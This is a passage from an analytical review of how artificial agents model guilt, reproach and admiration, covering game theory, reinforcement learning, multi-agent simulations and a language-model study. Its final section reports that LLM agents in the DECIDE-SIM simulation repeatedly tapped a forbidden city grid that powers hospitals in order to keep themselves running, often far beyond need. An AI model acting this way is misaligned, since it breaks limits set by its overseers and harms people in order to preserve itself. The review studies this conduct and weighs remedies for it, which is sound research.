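To find out what a player prefers, Lorini subtracts guilt from the original payoff. If Max defects while Mary cooperates, the outcome has a value of 0, but he could have made it 3. His guilt is therefore 3κ. With a κ of 1 for both players, the game becomes:

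| | Mary cooperates | Mary defects |
|---|---|---|
| Max cooperates | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| Max defects | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

Exploiting Mary is now worth 2 to Max, and cooperating with her is worth 3. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. With these payoffs, this requires κ to be at least 2/3. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however large κ is. If Mary defects, Max can't improve the worst payoff by cooperating, so he has nothing to feel guilty about. Guilt therefore makes cooperation possible in this game, but only if Max expects Mary to cooperate.

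The −1 in the table arises because the formula assigns guilt to Max as well as Mary when he cooperates and she exploits him. He could have raised the lowest payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so his cooperation was wrong by the norm. Most people would call this regret rather than guilt, and Lorini compares his definition to one from regret theory, which describes how anticipated regret affects people's choices.

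This extra guilt makes Max more cautious about cooperating. If p is the probability that Mary will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3p − (1 − p) to him and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so he should cooperate only if p is at least 2/3. If he felt guilty only about exploiting Mary, a probability of 1/2 would be enough.

The guilt in Lorini's formula is a forecast, like the expected self-reproach in the 2013 model. The formula also gives Max's level of guilt after the game, but this guilt does not carry over to the next game. His κ and his preferences stay the same.

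A designer could add the missing link by letting guilt raise κ. Suppose Max starts with a κ of 0.5, and each time he feels guilt, κ rises by a tenth of that guilt. Exploiting Mary is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 to him, so he does it and feels guilt of 1.5, which raises κ to 0.65. He exploits her once more and feels guilt of 1.95, which raises κ to about 0.85. From then on he prefers to cooperate with her. The designer would still have to decide whether κ can fall again. If it can't, a few bad experiences will affect Max's choices permanently.

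### Learning from penalties and praise

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. A designer can build a moral judgement into the reward. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi do this with "moral rewards", one of which penalises an agent for defecting against a cooperator.

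In the game above, such a penalty could have the same effect as Lorini's guilt and reduce Max's payoff for exploiting Mary from 5 to 2. But Lorini's agent takes the guilt into account before it has ever exploited anyone, whereas a learning agent has to receive the penalty first, often many times.

Suppose Max starts by believing that exploiting Mary is worth 5, and each time he does it, his estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the 2 he receives. It falls to 4.7, then 4.43, and so on. If he knows that cooperating is worth 3, he will exploit her eleven times before he prefers to cooperate. A higher learning rate would reduce this number but also make him more easily misled by an unusual result.

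In this process, Max keeps an estimate of how good an action is, but no guilt. The estimate stays the same until further rewards change it.

Harland and colleagues propose a cycle in which an agent acts, assesses what it has done (a post-execution appraisal), apologises, and then adjusts to the user's preferences. The agent ends up with a better idea of what its user wants. If a cleaning robot wakes a sleeping baby, it could learn that this user minds noise more than dust. To apologise sensibly, the robot has to know what it did and that the user minded, but it doesn't need a state of guilt.

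The judgement can also come from other agents. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) simulates 100 agents that live on an island and have to cross bridges to find food. On each trip out, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, and it drowns unless another agent rescues it. Agents can also starve, beg others for food, and ask them where the food is.

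Every agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), each with a value between −1 and 1. For example, an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current. In one version of the simulation, agents praise those who rescue others, share food or tell the truth, and blame those who don't. Praise strengthens an agent's existing tendency and blame weakens it, so blaming a coward makes it a little braver.

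Stenseke compared this with other things the agents could learn from. The table gives death rates after 1,000 simulated days, averaged over ten runs. A rate of 1 means five deaths a day.

| What the agents learn from | Death rate | Death rate if they also copy successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.45 | not tested |
| Self-interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 1.80 |

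Praise and blame reduced deaths only slightly compared with no learning. The difference is less than half the standard deviation of the runs without learning, so it could easily be due to chance. Stenseke's explanation is that praise made the agents reckless and too generous. They risked their lives in strong currents and gave away food they needed.

The rules of the simulation make excessive bravery hard to unlearn. When a rescue fails, both agents drown, so agents who were too brave never learn from the failure, and those who survive receive only praise. The agents with mixed aims did better, which suggests that the problem is what the others praise, and that learning from an evaluation can work if the evaluation takes risk into account.

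Stenseke's agents have no pride or shame, so praise directly changes the value of a virtue, and the new value lasts until the agent receives more feedback. That value can outlast the agent, because most agents that die are replaced by new ones, each with virtues that are the average of two randomly chosen agents' virtues.

### Admiring someone and copying them

In the 2013 model, Mary admires Max for stopping the robber, but her admiration has no further effect. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) uses admiration to select whom an agent should learn from. It bases its logic on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that people recognise moral exemplars through admiration and then study what those exemplars are like.

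An agent learns from an exemplar in three steps:

1. It admires another agent's action if it is pleased and believes that the action was good. An action is good if the states it brings about are worth more than the states it ends, added up over a chosen period.
2. It regards the other agent as an exemplar once it has admired that agent n times.
3. It looks for the exemplar's traits and adopts them. A trait is a type of action that the exemplar performs in a type of situation.

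The program finds a trait by generalising from a few observations. If the exemplar is truthful when talking to Alice, to Bob and to Charlie, the program infers that it is truthful when talking to anyone. This requires far fewer examples than reinforcement learning usually does, and the learner doesn't have to make the mistakes itself.

Govindarajulu and colleagues tested part of this in a simulated marketplace. One agent has a new item and an old item to sell and describes both correctly. A second agent watches, learns the trait, and then answers correctly when asked about an item of its own. But the researchers specified from the start that the first agent was an exemplar, so the simulation shows that an agent can learn a trait from an exemplar but does not test the role of admiration.

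The trait it learned is also narrower than honesty. According to the formula, the second agent says what it believes when doing so has positive utility. The formula doesn't specify what the agent should do when telling the truth has negative utility, which is when honesty matters most.

A larger problem with the third step is that the learner can adopt any trait of an exemplar, including traits it has never admired. Suppose n is 3, and Mary has admired Max for stopping three robberies. She also notices that he takes other people's candy whenever he sees some. By the definition, she learns this trait too. To prevent this, the program could require that the trait explain the actions she admired, or check each new trait against Mary's values before she adopts it.

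An exemplar also can't lose that status in the program, although it can in Zagzebski's theory. The program counts only admiration, so if Max later stole from Mary every day, her reproach wouldn't cancel any of her earlier admiration. Mary could change her mind about him if the program subtracted reproach from the count or gave more weight to recent actions.

Stenseke's agents copy others without admiring them. When an agent meets another at random, it copies all of the other's virtues if the two have the same aims and the other has been more successful. Among selfish agents, this raised the death rate from 3.04 to 4.08. An agent that imitates others needs some standard for choosing them, and it will pick up whatever traits score well on that standard.

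### What guilt does to people's later choices

Designers often defend these mechanisms by pointing to how guilt works in people. In 2007, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues argued that emotions rarely cause actions directly and influence behaviour mainly because people learn from how their past actions felt and anticipate how an action would feel. On this view, Max's guilt about the candy would matter mostly because he learns from it and, the next time he is tempted, expects to feel it again if he gives in.

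The 2013 model does something close to this before an action, but it lacks the feedback. In the earlier numerical example, Max underestimated his self-reproach. If he learned from this, he would expect more of it next time. He would still steal the candy, but a slightly better chance of getting it by asking would change his choice. A designer could add this correction without changing Max's values.

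The ethical adaptor fits Baumeister and colleagues' account less well, because a rise in guilt directly removes a weapon. This mismatch is no reason to redesign it, because although a person may benefit from thinking over what went wrong, with an armed robot it is probably safer to stop first and find the cause later.

Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au found that people who felt guilty after playing selfishly in a bargaining game were more generous when they played again. When researchers only measure guilt, such a link could also arise because people who are prone to guilt are more generous anyway. Experiments that cause guilt and include a control group give stronger evidence that guilt itself changes later choices.

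Guilt doesn't always lead to the same behaviour. Arkin and colleagues describe a model of guilt about prejudice, by the psychologist David Amodio and colleagues, in which a person who feels guilty is at first less inclined to interact with the person they wronged. They become more inclined when an opportunity to repair the damage comes up. A program that translated guilt into a fixed tendency to approach or avoid the victim would get one of these phases wrong.

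Making amends can also harm other people. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues found that guilty people compensated their victims more at a third party's expense than at their own. In the candy story, Max might give Mary a candy that he had promised to Tom. Mary would be satisfied and Max would feel better, but Tom would lose out. Someone who looked only at how Max treated Mary would conclude that guilt had made him more generous.

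### Would a plain penalty do the same work?

A sceptic could say that the word "guilt" adds nothing to these programs, because an agent that lost points for bad actions would avoid them just as well. The strength of this objection depends on what each program stores after judging an action.

| Design | What it keeps | When that ends | Emotion or evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical adaptor | A running total of guilt | When people review the mission or override the adaptor | An emotion, but with no record of its cause or target |
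| Hope and fear about plans | An emotion about the current plan | When the plan ends | An emotion about the future |
| Lorini's guilt | Nothing | Immediately after the choice | A forecast of an emotion |
| Moral rewards | An estimate of how good each action is | When later rewards change it | An evaluation |
| Acting, assessing and apologising | The user's preferences | When the agent revises them | An evaluation |
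| Praise and blame | The strength of three virtues | When later feedback changes it | An evaluation |
| Admiration for exemplars | Whom the agent admired, how often, and the traits it learned | Never | An emotion with a cause and a target |

The sceptic is right about the adaptor, because the helicopter would have lost the use of the same weapons at the same moments if Arkin and colleagues had called its number a "damage score". They explain that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable that changes the robot's behaviour. The robot also can't adapt its response to what went wrong, because the number doesn't record its cause. It loses the use of its bombs whether they were more powerful than expected or the map was wrong.

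Lorini's guilt is also equivalent to a penalty in any one game, since a designer could write the final payoffs into the table. The formula is useful because it uses a norm to calculate which outcomes in a new game should cause guilt and how much, so the designer doesn't have to go through them one by one. This advantage comes from the norm and the measure of responsibility, and doesn't depend on calling the penalty guilt.

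The case for an emotion is stronger when the right response depends on who did what to whom. Suppose that in one week Max loses his own candy, Max steals Mary's, and Charlie steals Tom's, and each event has an intensity of 1. A plain penalty would be −1 each time, but Max should respond differently to each event. He could look for his own candy, compensate Mary, and tell Charlie to give Tom's candy back. The 2013 model would record distress, self-reproach and reproach, each with the goal or value it came from and the agent it is directed at. These records contain enough to choose between the three responses, although the model doesn't use them that way.

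Similarly, Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* reports that people in clinical and empirical studies often connect their guilt to specific past actions that broke a moral or social standard and for which they take responsibility. A person who knows which action he feels guilty about also knows what he would have to put right.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that an agent can learn to make amends without any emotion. If it remembers taking Mary's candy and a designer rewards it for giving the candy back, it will compensate her after enough practice. The agent must have the relevant information, but an emotion is only one way of storing it.

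That seems correct, but the emotion still has a practical advantage. A designer can write one rule, such as "if you reproach yourself for harming someone, compensate them", and it will apply to Mary's candy, Tom's umbrella and cases the designer never thought of. An agent that learns only from penalties may need new experience in each case, unless it generalises well. The advantage is less certain for large language models, which can often work out from a plain description what someone should do about a broken umbrella, so a sentence about guilt in their instructions may add little.

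A target can also make an agent's response too narrow, as it did for people in de Hooge and colleagues' research. If self-reproach leads Max only to compensate Mary, he may well take the candy he promised to Tom. A penalty for the total harm he causes would also count Tom's loss. To avoid this problem, a program can use the emotion to suggest a plan and then evaluate that plan like any other. In the 2013 model, breaking the promise to Tom would add expected self-reproach to the plan if breaking it violates one of Max's values.

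An experiment could measure how much an emotion's recorded cause and target affect what the agent decides next. One group of agents would keep complete records of their emotions, and a second would keep only the intensities. A third would keep complete records with the targets mixed up, so that Max might feel guilty towards Charlie for stealing from Mary. If the agents with correct records compensated their victims more often than the other two groups, the additional information would be affecting their decisions. The demonstrations by Arkin and colleagues and by Govindarajulu and colleagues don't include such a comparison. Stenseke's simulation compares different kinds of feedback, but its agents have no emotions.

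## What happens when agents in a group feel guilt and reproach each other?

If Max steals Mary's candy in front of other people, he may face their reproach as well as his own. If he remembers how they reacted, he can anticipate the same reaction the next time he is tempted to steal. The 2013 model doesn't include this memory.

*Normative Emotional Agents* (Argente, Del Val and colleagues, 2020) uses a taxi rank to show how emotions about one action can affect later decisions. Drivers are supposed to join the back of the queue, but one goes to the front and gets more customers. The others appraise what he did, respond with anger or reproach, and perhaps start to avoid him. Depending on his personality, he may feel ashamed because they reject him or satisfied because he earned more. At the next rank, he can consider how he felt and how he expects the others to react.

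The loop can also change the driver's own standards, which can strengthen or weaken the norm. If the rejection affects him badly enough, he may adopt the rule as his own and follow it for its own sake. But Argente and colleagues suggest that if the extra money makes him very happy, he may adopt the opposite principle and always put his profits first.

The other drivers' reproach is an emotional sanction, a punishment that consists of showing a feeling. No authority has to impose it, but it works only if the driver notices it and cares.

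### A queue outside a grocery store

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021), in *Noe*, built such a loop into a BDI agent and simulated a society of 400 of them. The agents move between their homes and a grocery store, which can serve eight customers per time step. Each agent's health, at most 100, falls by 1 per step, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. When its health drops below 80, it sets out to get food. If the store is full, the agent can follow the society's one norm and wait in line, or it can push in ahead of others, who then have to wait longer.

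In each step, a Noe agent does the following:

1. It observes its surroundings, including the emotions that others express, and chooses an action.
2. It checks whether its own action kept the norm and responds with an emotion about itself.
3. It looks at what the others did and directs positive emotions at those who kept the norm and negative ones at those who broke it.

In the second and third steps, agents appraise an action after it has been carried out. An agent that receives negative emotions from others also develops a negative emotion about itself, which Tzeng and colleagues compare to shame or guilt.

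Noe represents an emotion as a positive or negative number, so reproach and anger are indistinguishable in the program. Each emotion has a fixed strength and fades within two steps, but several can add up. An agent receives a reward of 1 for keeping the norm with a positive emotion, −1 for breaking it with a negative one, and −500 for dying.

The emotions around an agent also affect how it weighs its options. Tzeng and colleagues draw on psychological research in which people in a bad mood, or among hostile people, overestimate bad outcomes. Their algorithm multiplies the expected result of an action by an "amplifier" that depends on the emotions around the agent. The amplifier can change the agent's choice only if it affects some outcomes more than others. Suppose pushing in brings a benefit of 5 and disapproval of −2, for a total of 3, while waiting is worth 2. Doubling both totals gives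 6 and 4, so the agent still pushes in. If only the disapproval doubles, pushing in is worth 1 and the agent waits.

Tzeng and colleagues compared Noe with three other societies. Obedient agents always queue. Anarchic agents push in whenever they can't get food. Sanctioning agents reward and punish each other directly and learn from this, but have no emotions. The table shows averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps.

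| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Average health | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

The norm took hold after about 100 steps in the Noe society and about 1,500 in the sanctioning society. During this longer delay, agents who had not yet learned to queue took advantage of those who had, and some who waited their turn starved. The sanctioning society's short waits and good health are misleading, since over 40% of its members died and the survivors had less competition for food.

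Noe agents did about as well as obedient agents, although they were free to push in. Tzeng and colleagues report that the small difference in deaths between these two societies is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but their effect size of 0.65 standard deviations is too small to reach that level with ten runs per society.

It is less clear how much of Noe's success comes from emotions. Unlike sanctioning agents, Noe agents estimate the consequences of keeping or breaking the norm before they act, and Tzeng and colleagues give this as a reason for the lower number of deaths. To separate the two effects, they would need a fifth society whose agents estimate consequences but have no emotions.

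The experiment covers only part of what the words "emergence" and "robustness" in the paper's full title suggest. The agents know the norm from the start, so only the habit of following it emerges. Once established, the habit lasted until the end of the simulation, but Tzeng and colleagues didn't disturb it, for instance by adding newcomers who push in, so we don't know how robust it is. They also assumed that every agent expresses its true emotions and reads everyone else's correctly.

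### Self-image and social image

A Noe agent reacts to the emotions around it, but its decision doesn't clearly separate how it will judge itself from how others will judge it. Taverner, Cordova and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes* that earlier agents generally covered only one link between norms and emotions. For example, some reacted emotionally to a violation, while others anticipated pride or guilt before acting. Taverner and colleagues' design combines the pride or guilt an agent expects to feel (its self-image) with the gratitude or disgust it expects from others (its social image).

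The agent gives a score to keeping the norm and another to breaking it, and picks the higher one:

score = (weight of self-image × expected self-image) + (weight of social image × expected social image) + (weight of utility × expected utility)

To estimate its social image, the agent takes the average number of agents who reacted with gratitude or disgust on past occasions and divides it by the number of other agents. The self-image depends on σ, its current mood on a scale from −1 (guilt) to 1 (pride), and on Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, its tendencies to feel pride and guilt:

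- expected self-image from keeping the norm = (σ + Δ⁺)²
- expected self-image from breaking it = 1 − (σ + Δ⁻)²

Taverner and colleagues apply this to two drivers in a 60 km/h zone. For both, speeding has a utility of 0.75, against 0.25 for keeping to the limit. The first driver is prone to both pride and guilt and cares a lot about both images. He scores 2.11 for keeping to the limit and −0.19 for speeding, so he keeps to it. The second rarely feels guilt and cares little about either image. He scores 0.38 for keeping to the limit and 0.48 for speeding, so he accelerates.

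The example contains two errors. It describes the first driver's mood as calm (σ = 0) but calculates with 0.5. More importantly, the formula adds expected disgust to the score for speeding when disgust should lower it, so a driver who expects more disgust is more likely to speed. Correcting both errors doesn't change either driver's decision.

A third problem, which is harder to fix, is that guilt can cause an agent to commit further violations. If the first driver feels as guilty as possible, σ is −1 and both his tendencies are 1, so his expected self-image is (−1 + 1)² = 0 from keeping to the limit and 1 − (−1 + 1)² = 1 from speeding. His scores become 0.43 for keeping to the limit and 1.50 for speeding, so he now speeds, and would still do so if disgust counted against speeding. A designer who wants guilt to discourage further violations needs a different formula for self-image.

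A simulation would probably have revealed this, but Taverner and colleagues only worked through the example by hand. They also mention that the agent has the same expectations for every norm, so a driver whose neighbours were disgusted by his queue-jumping would expect them to be just as disgusted by his speeding. Argente and colleagues specified an architecture that covers the whole loop, from the emotion after a violation to the agent adopting a norm as its own, but they didn't validate it, as Tzeng and colleagues point out. Of these three designs, only Noe has results from a simulated society.

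### Would guilt survive among agents without it?

Every agent in the Noe society has the same emotions, which leaves out the risk that agents who feel no guilt could take advantage of those who do. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) studied this risk in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. They used evolutionary game theory, which examines how strategies spread when agents tend to copy whoever earns more.

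The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each agent has a guilt level that starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever it defects, which it considers wrong. When the level reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can relieve its guilt, which lowers its payoff by γ (gamma). An agent with a threshold of zero feels guilty after its first defection, and one with an infinite threshold never feels guilty.

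The guilty agent's loss can stand for an apology or for self-punishment. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* explains that the apology is an honest sign that the agent intends to cooperate from now on, and that it doesn't have to benefit the victim. If Max apologised to Mary in this way, he would suffer for it, but she wouldn't get her candy back. Lorini's guilt, by contrast, lowers the value of an outcome but involves no apology or penance that a partner could see.

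In one of the cases that Pereira and colleagues studied, a game has ten rounds. Two agents who cooperate get 1 each per round, and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The three strategies that matter most are:

- **Guilty and reforming:** defects in the first round, pays for its guilt, then cooperates.
- **Guilty but unreformed:** pays for its guilt but keeps defecting.
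- **Guilt-free:** always defects and never pays.

Pereira and colleagues compared non-social guilt, which an agent feels whenever it defects, with social guilt, which it feels after defecting only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt for defecting.

Suppose Max is the reforming type with non-social guilt, Charlie is guilt-free, and γ is 1.1. In the first round both defect and get 0, and guilt lowers Max's payoff by 1.1. He then cooperates for nine rounds while Charlie exploits him, and loses another 9. Max averages −10.1 ÷ 10 = −1.01 per round, and Charlie averages 18 ÷ 10 = 1.80. If Max has social guilt instead, he sees that Charlie shows no guilt, so he feels none either and keeps defecting, and both get 0.

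| Average payoff per round (γ = 1.1) | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Two reforming agents | 0.79 each | 0.79 each |
| Reforming agent with guilt-free agent | −1.01 and 1.80 | 0 each |
| Reforming agent with unreformed agent | −1.01 and 0.70 | −1.01 and 0.70 |
| Two guilt-free agents | 0 each | 0 each |

With non-social guilt, a guilt-free agent scores higher than a reforming one, whoever the partner is. It gets 1.80 with a reforming partner, compared with 0.79 for a reforming agent, and 0 with a guilt-free partner, compared with −1.01. Even if guilt carried no penalty, Max would lose 0.9 per round to Charlie. In the simulations, guilt-free defectors took over the population at every level of guilt penalty.

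With social guilt, the reforming agent does no worse than Charlie against a partner that feels no guilt, and does better against other reforming agents. But the unreformed agent can still exploit it by showing guilt and then defecting again.

Guilt therefore has to reduce an agent's payoff enough to make insincere displays unprofitable. In a population split evenly between reforming and unreformed agents, the reforming agents average −0.11 and the unreformed −0.20. If γ were only 0.5, the reforming agents would average −0.05 and the unreformed 0.40. Pereira and colleagues show that, by this measure, reforming agents beat both kinds of defector in this game if γ is between 1 and 9. Above 9, they would lose more from guilt than they gain from nine rounds of cooperation.

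The reforming strategy is the most common in a much narrower range, about 1.0 to 1.5. One reason is that agents who always cooperate can displace the reforming agents. They never defect, so guilt never lowers their payoff, and once γ is above 1 they have a slight advantage in an evenly split population. Defectors who feel no guilt can then exploit these cooperators. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost instead of twice, the range widened to about 1.0 to 5.0.

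Pereira and colleagues also tested less sensitive agents, who defect several times before their guilt reaches the threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer rounds to recover the cost. The reforming agents beat both kinds of defector only if γ is below 6 when G is 3, and below 2 when G is 7.

### The cost of watching other people

Social guilt requires an agent to find out whether its partner feels guilty. In the 2017 model, finding out did not reduce the agent's payoff. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), it does, and social and non-social guilt compete in the same population.

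In a population where everyone can meet everyone, social guilt, non-social guilt and guilt-free defection spread in a cycle. When most agents have social guilt, an agent with non-social guilt does better because it doesn't lose any payoff by watching others. Non-social guilt then spreads until guilt-free defectors exploit the agents that have it. Once defectors are common, social guilt can spread again, provided that guilt and watching both reduce payoffs by little enough. In the ten-round game with a γ of 1.1, watching has to reduce an agent's payoff by less than about 0.72 for social guilt to beat guilt-free defection.

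Cimpeanu and colleagues then restricted whom the agents could meet and copy. In some simulations, 900 agents on a grid each interacted with four neighbours. In others, 1,000 agents belonged to networks in which most had few links and a small number had many. Social guilt did much better on the grid than in the mixed population. With the same payoffs as in the table above and little or no cost for watching, it dominated the grid at guilt costs from about 1 to 8. On the uneven networks, non-social guilt also became common when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, although it had never become established in the mixed population.

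Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If Max's neighbours also reform after defecting, he rarely meets someone like Charlie, so he has less need to watch for exploiters. Clusters also help agents who cooperate without guilt. On the grid with the higher benefit, these agents dominated over a wide range of costs, so the high cooperation there isn't evidence that guilt was necessary. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports the same advantage for guilt on both kinds of network.

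These models may not be about guilt at all, since their agents only follow strategies. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, another evolutionary study of guilt and apology, acknowledges that such games cannot represent emotions. It argues that they are still informative, because if selection favours a behaviour that guilt causes in people, it should favour guilt too. This is reasonable as long as guilt is the main cause of the behaviour. But an agent could follow the reforming strategy purely out of self-interest, and the model would represent both cases the same way.

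The models also leave out accidental defection, so an agent that wants to cooperate never has anything to feel guilty about. They don't cover cases like Max's mistake with the similar-looking candy, where an apology might do the most good.

Another simplification is to assume that an agent always knows what its partner's guilt means. The same expression can have opposite meanings, depending on when it appears. If Charlie looks regretful after exploiting Max, he may cooperate next time, but if he looks regretful after missing a chance to exploit him, he probably won't. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports experiments in which generative AI models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners who displayed emotions, including both kinds of regret. The models cooperated more with partners who showed positive rather than negative emotions,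 even when they had to recognise the emotion from an unlabelled face. Partners' reputations and strategies also affected cooperation.

### Can reproach enforce a harmful norm?

These mechanisms also work for bad norms, because a Noe agent never evaluates the norm it enforces. If a designer changed "join the back of the queue" to "let people from our village go first", witnesses would direct the same negative emotions at an outsider who kept her place in the queue, and the program would record their discrimination as compliance with the norm.

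The taxi example includes a mild case of this. The regulations that Argente and colleagues quote give the first taxi priority, but another driver may accept a customer who still prefers his taxi after he has explained this rule. The other drivers frown on this anyway, so their reproach punishes a driver for something that the law allows and the customer wants.

The evolutionary models have a similar limitation, because "cooperation" in them means cooperation between the players. Suppose two shops agree to keep their prices high. Each could earn more by undercutting the other, but both would earn less if both did so. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the agreement counts as cooperating. Guilt about undercutting would help the shops keep their prices high, and the payoffs don't include the customers' losses.

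One reply is that guilt is more than discomfort about not conforming. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that people feel guilty about a moral judgement they made earlier and now consider wrong. A shopkeeper who never believed in the price agreement would have no reason to feel guilty about breaking it. This may be true of people, but the simulated agents make no such judgement and treat defection as wrong whatever the agreement is.

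Agents with their own values are in a better position. In the 2013 model, Mary reproaches people only for violating values she holds, so she won't help to enforce a norm she rejects. But Max can still follow a norm he hardly believes in because he thinks his society values it. Suppose his village disapproves of feeding strangers. Max barely shares this value, so his own priority r is 0.1, but he believes the village shares it strongly, so d is 0.8. He would like to give a hungry stranger his lunch, which has an importance of 0.7, is certain to work and has a cost of 1. His expected self-reproach of 0.9 is greater than his expected joy of 0.7, so he doesn't give the stranger his lunch.

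If the other villagers privately care as little as Max does, they would hardly reproach him, because in this model the strength of their reproach depends on their own priorities. A designer could let Max correct d by watching how people react to violations. But if everyone overestimates d in the same way, nobody feeds a stranger, and the villagers can't learn how mild the reaction would be, or how few people support the norm, until somebody breaks it.

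Noe agents consider consequences, which offers some protection against harmful norms. The penalty for dying is 500 times the penalty for breaking the norm, so an agent has a strong reason to break a norm that would starve it. But if the penalty covers only the agent's own death, it gives the agent no reason to break a norm that starves someone else. Neither Tzeng and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues simulated a harmful norm. Simulating Noe agents under a norm that disadvantages some of them could show whether compliance still reaches 99% and how many of the disadvantaged agents die.

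Noe agents also judge each other only by whether they kept the norm, not by the consequences. An agent that cuts in line because it is about to starve gets the same reaction as one that is impatient. If witnesses considered the reason for a violation and the harm it prevented, they could excuse the starving agent, as well as one that broke a harmful norm to help those the norm harms. To do this, they would need to infer other agents' motives, which Noe agents don't currently do.

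## Does a guilt signal make language-model agents behave better?

An agent built on a large language model usually reads a description of its situation and writes its next action, without a formula that weighs expected guilt against expected gain. A designer can therefore try to make guilt affect its choices by adding guilt to the description. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tried this in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Their agents broke an explicit prohibition much less often when a sentence about guilt appeared after each violation. Guilt may not have been the reason, though, because a plain reminder might have worked as well.

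### Four agents and a power grid

In DECIDE-SIM, four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent loses 1 unit of power per turn, and an agent that runs out shuts down permanently. Agents can draw up to 5 units per turn from a shared battery, or 10 units from a city grid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that tapping it directly harms people, and that it is forbidden. Agents can also send messages, and they can give each other power if they meet at a discussion table. Moving to another location takes a whole turn.

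Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive. In the scarce condition, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and the shared battery holds 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. In the other two conditions, they start with 15 or 30 units each and don't need to draw anything. So no agent has to use the grid as long as the others take only their share of the battery.

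Mohammadi and Yavari first ran 11 models without a guilt system, ten times in each condition, and found large differences. In the scarce condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tapped the grid 36 times per run, gaining 360 units when together they lacked only 10. Even when they started with 30 units each, they tapped it about 25 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never tapped it, but only 45% of them survived in the scarce condition. They emptied the battery without dividing it evenly.

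Most of the violations were not needed for survival. A single tap gets an agent through the scarce condition, so four taps would have saved the whole group even if nobody had used the battery.

### From a violation to a sentence

Mohammadi and Yavari then added their guilt system to two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. The program keeps two numbers for each agent, one for guilt and one for satisfaction. It labels them "cortisol" and "endorphin", after the hormones. Both start at 0, can't exceed 10, and change every turn:

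- **Guilt** falls by 1, then rises by 10 if the agent tapped the grid.
- **Satisfaction** falls by 1, then rises by 8 if the agent gave or received power and by 5 if it is at the discussion table.

When one of the numbers passes a threshold, a sentence appears in the agent's next description of its situation. The guilt sentence describes a strong feeling of guilt and continues, "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake." The satisfaction sentence describes a feeling of connection to the group.

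Mohammadi and Yavari don't give the threshold, but they chose the numbers so that guilt would affect the agent for about three turns. A threshold of 7 would fit. If an agent taps the grid on turn 4, its guilt is 10 on turn 5, 9 on turn 6 and 8 on turn 7, and the sentence is gone on turn 8. Another tap restarts this countdown but can't raise guilt above 10, so an agent that has tapped the grid five times in a row has the same guilt as one that has just tapped it once.

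Another version adds a "moral memory". After each violation, the program stores an entry with the turn, the act, the level of guilt and the impulse to put things right. The agent can still read this entry after its guilt has faded.

The system is a very simple form of post-execution appraisal. Max's program compares his beliefs with his values, whereas this one only checks whether the agent tapped the grid. An agent that drains the battery and leaves the others to shut down therefore gets no guilt signal. If an agent taps the grid to save another, it gets as strong a signal as one that hoards. Mohammadi and Yavari acknowledge that they defined the violation in advance, and suggest that future agents should recognise unethical actions themselves. The system also changes only the model's input, so the model learns nothing permanently, unlike an agent trained with moral rewards.

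### What changed

The table shows the average number of violations per run across all four agents. "Instructions only" means the prompt described the feelings in advance and the program tracked no guilt.

| Starting power and model | No guilt system | Instructions only | Guilt system | Guilt system with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, Gemini | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 units, Qwen | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
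| 15 units, Gemini | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| 15 units, Qwen | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 units, Gemini | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 30 units, Qwen | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

In the scarce condition, the share of turns on which agents tapped the grid fell from 69% to about 15% for Gemini and from 60% to 13% for Qwen. Relative to the starting rates, violations fell by more than three quarters. Mohammadi and Yavari understate this by reporting drops of 54 and 47 percentage points as reductions of 54% and 47%. The effect is also very unlikely to be chance, because for both models and in all three conditions, every run with the guilt system had fewer violations than any run without it.

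The signal's timing explains part of the pattern. An agent receives no guilt signal until it has tapped the grid once, so the system can't deter a first violation. Qwen agents with memory averaged 3.9 violations per run in the scarce condition, with very little variation between runs, as we would expect if nearly every agent tapped the grid once and then stopped. However, Mohammadi and Yavari don't report violations for each agent.

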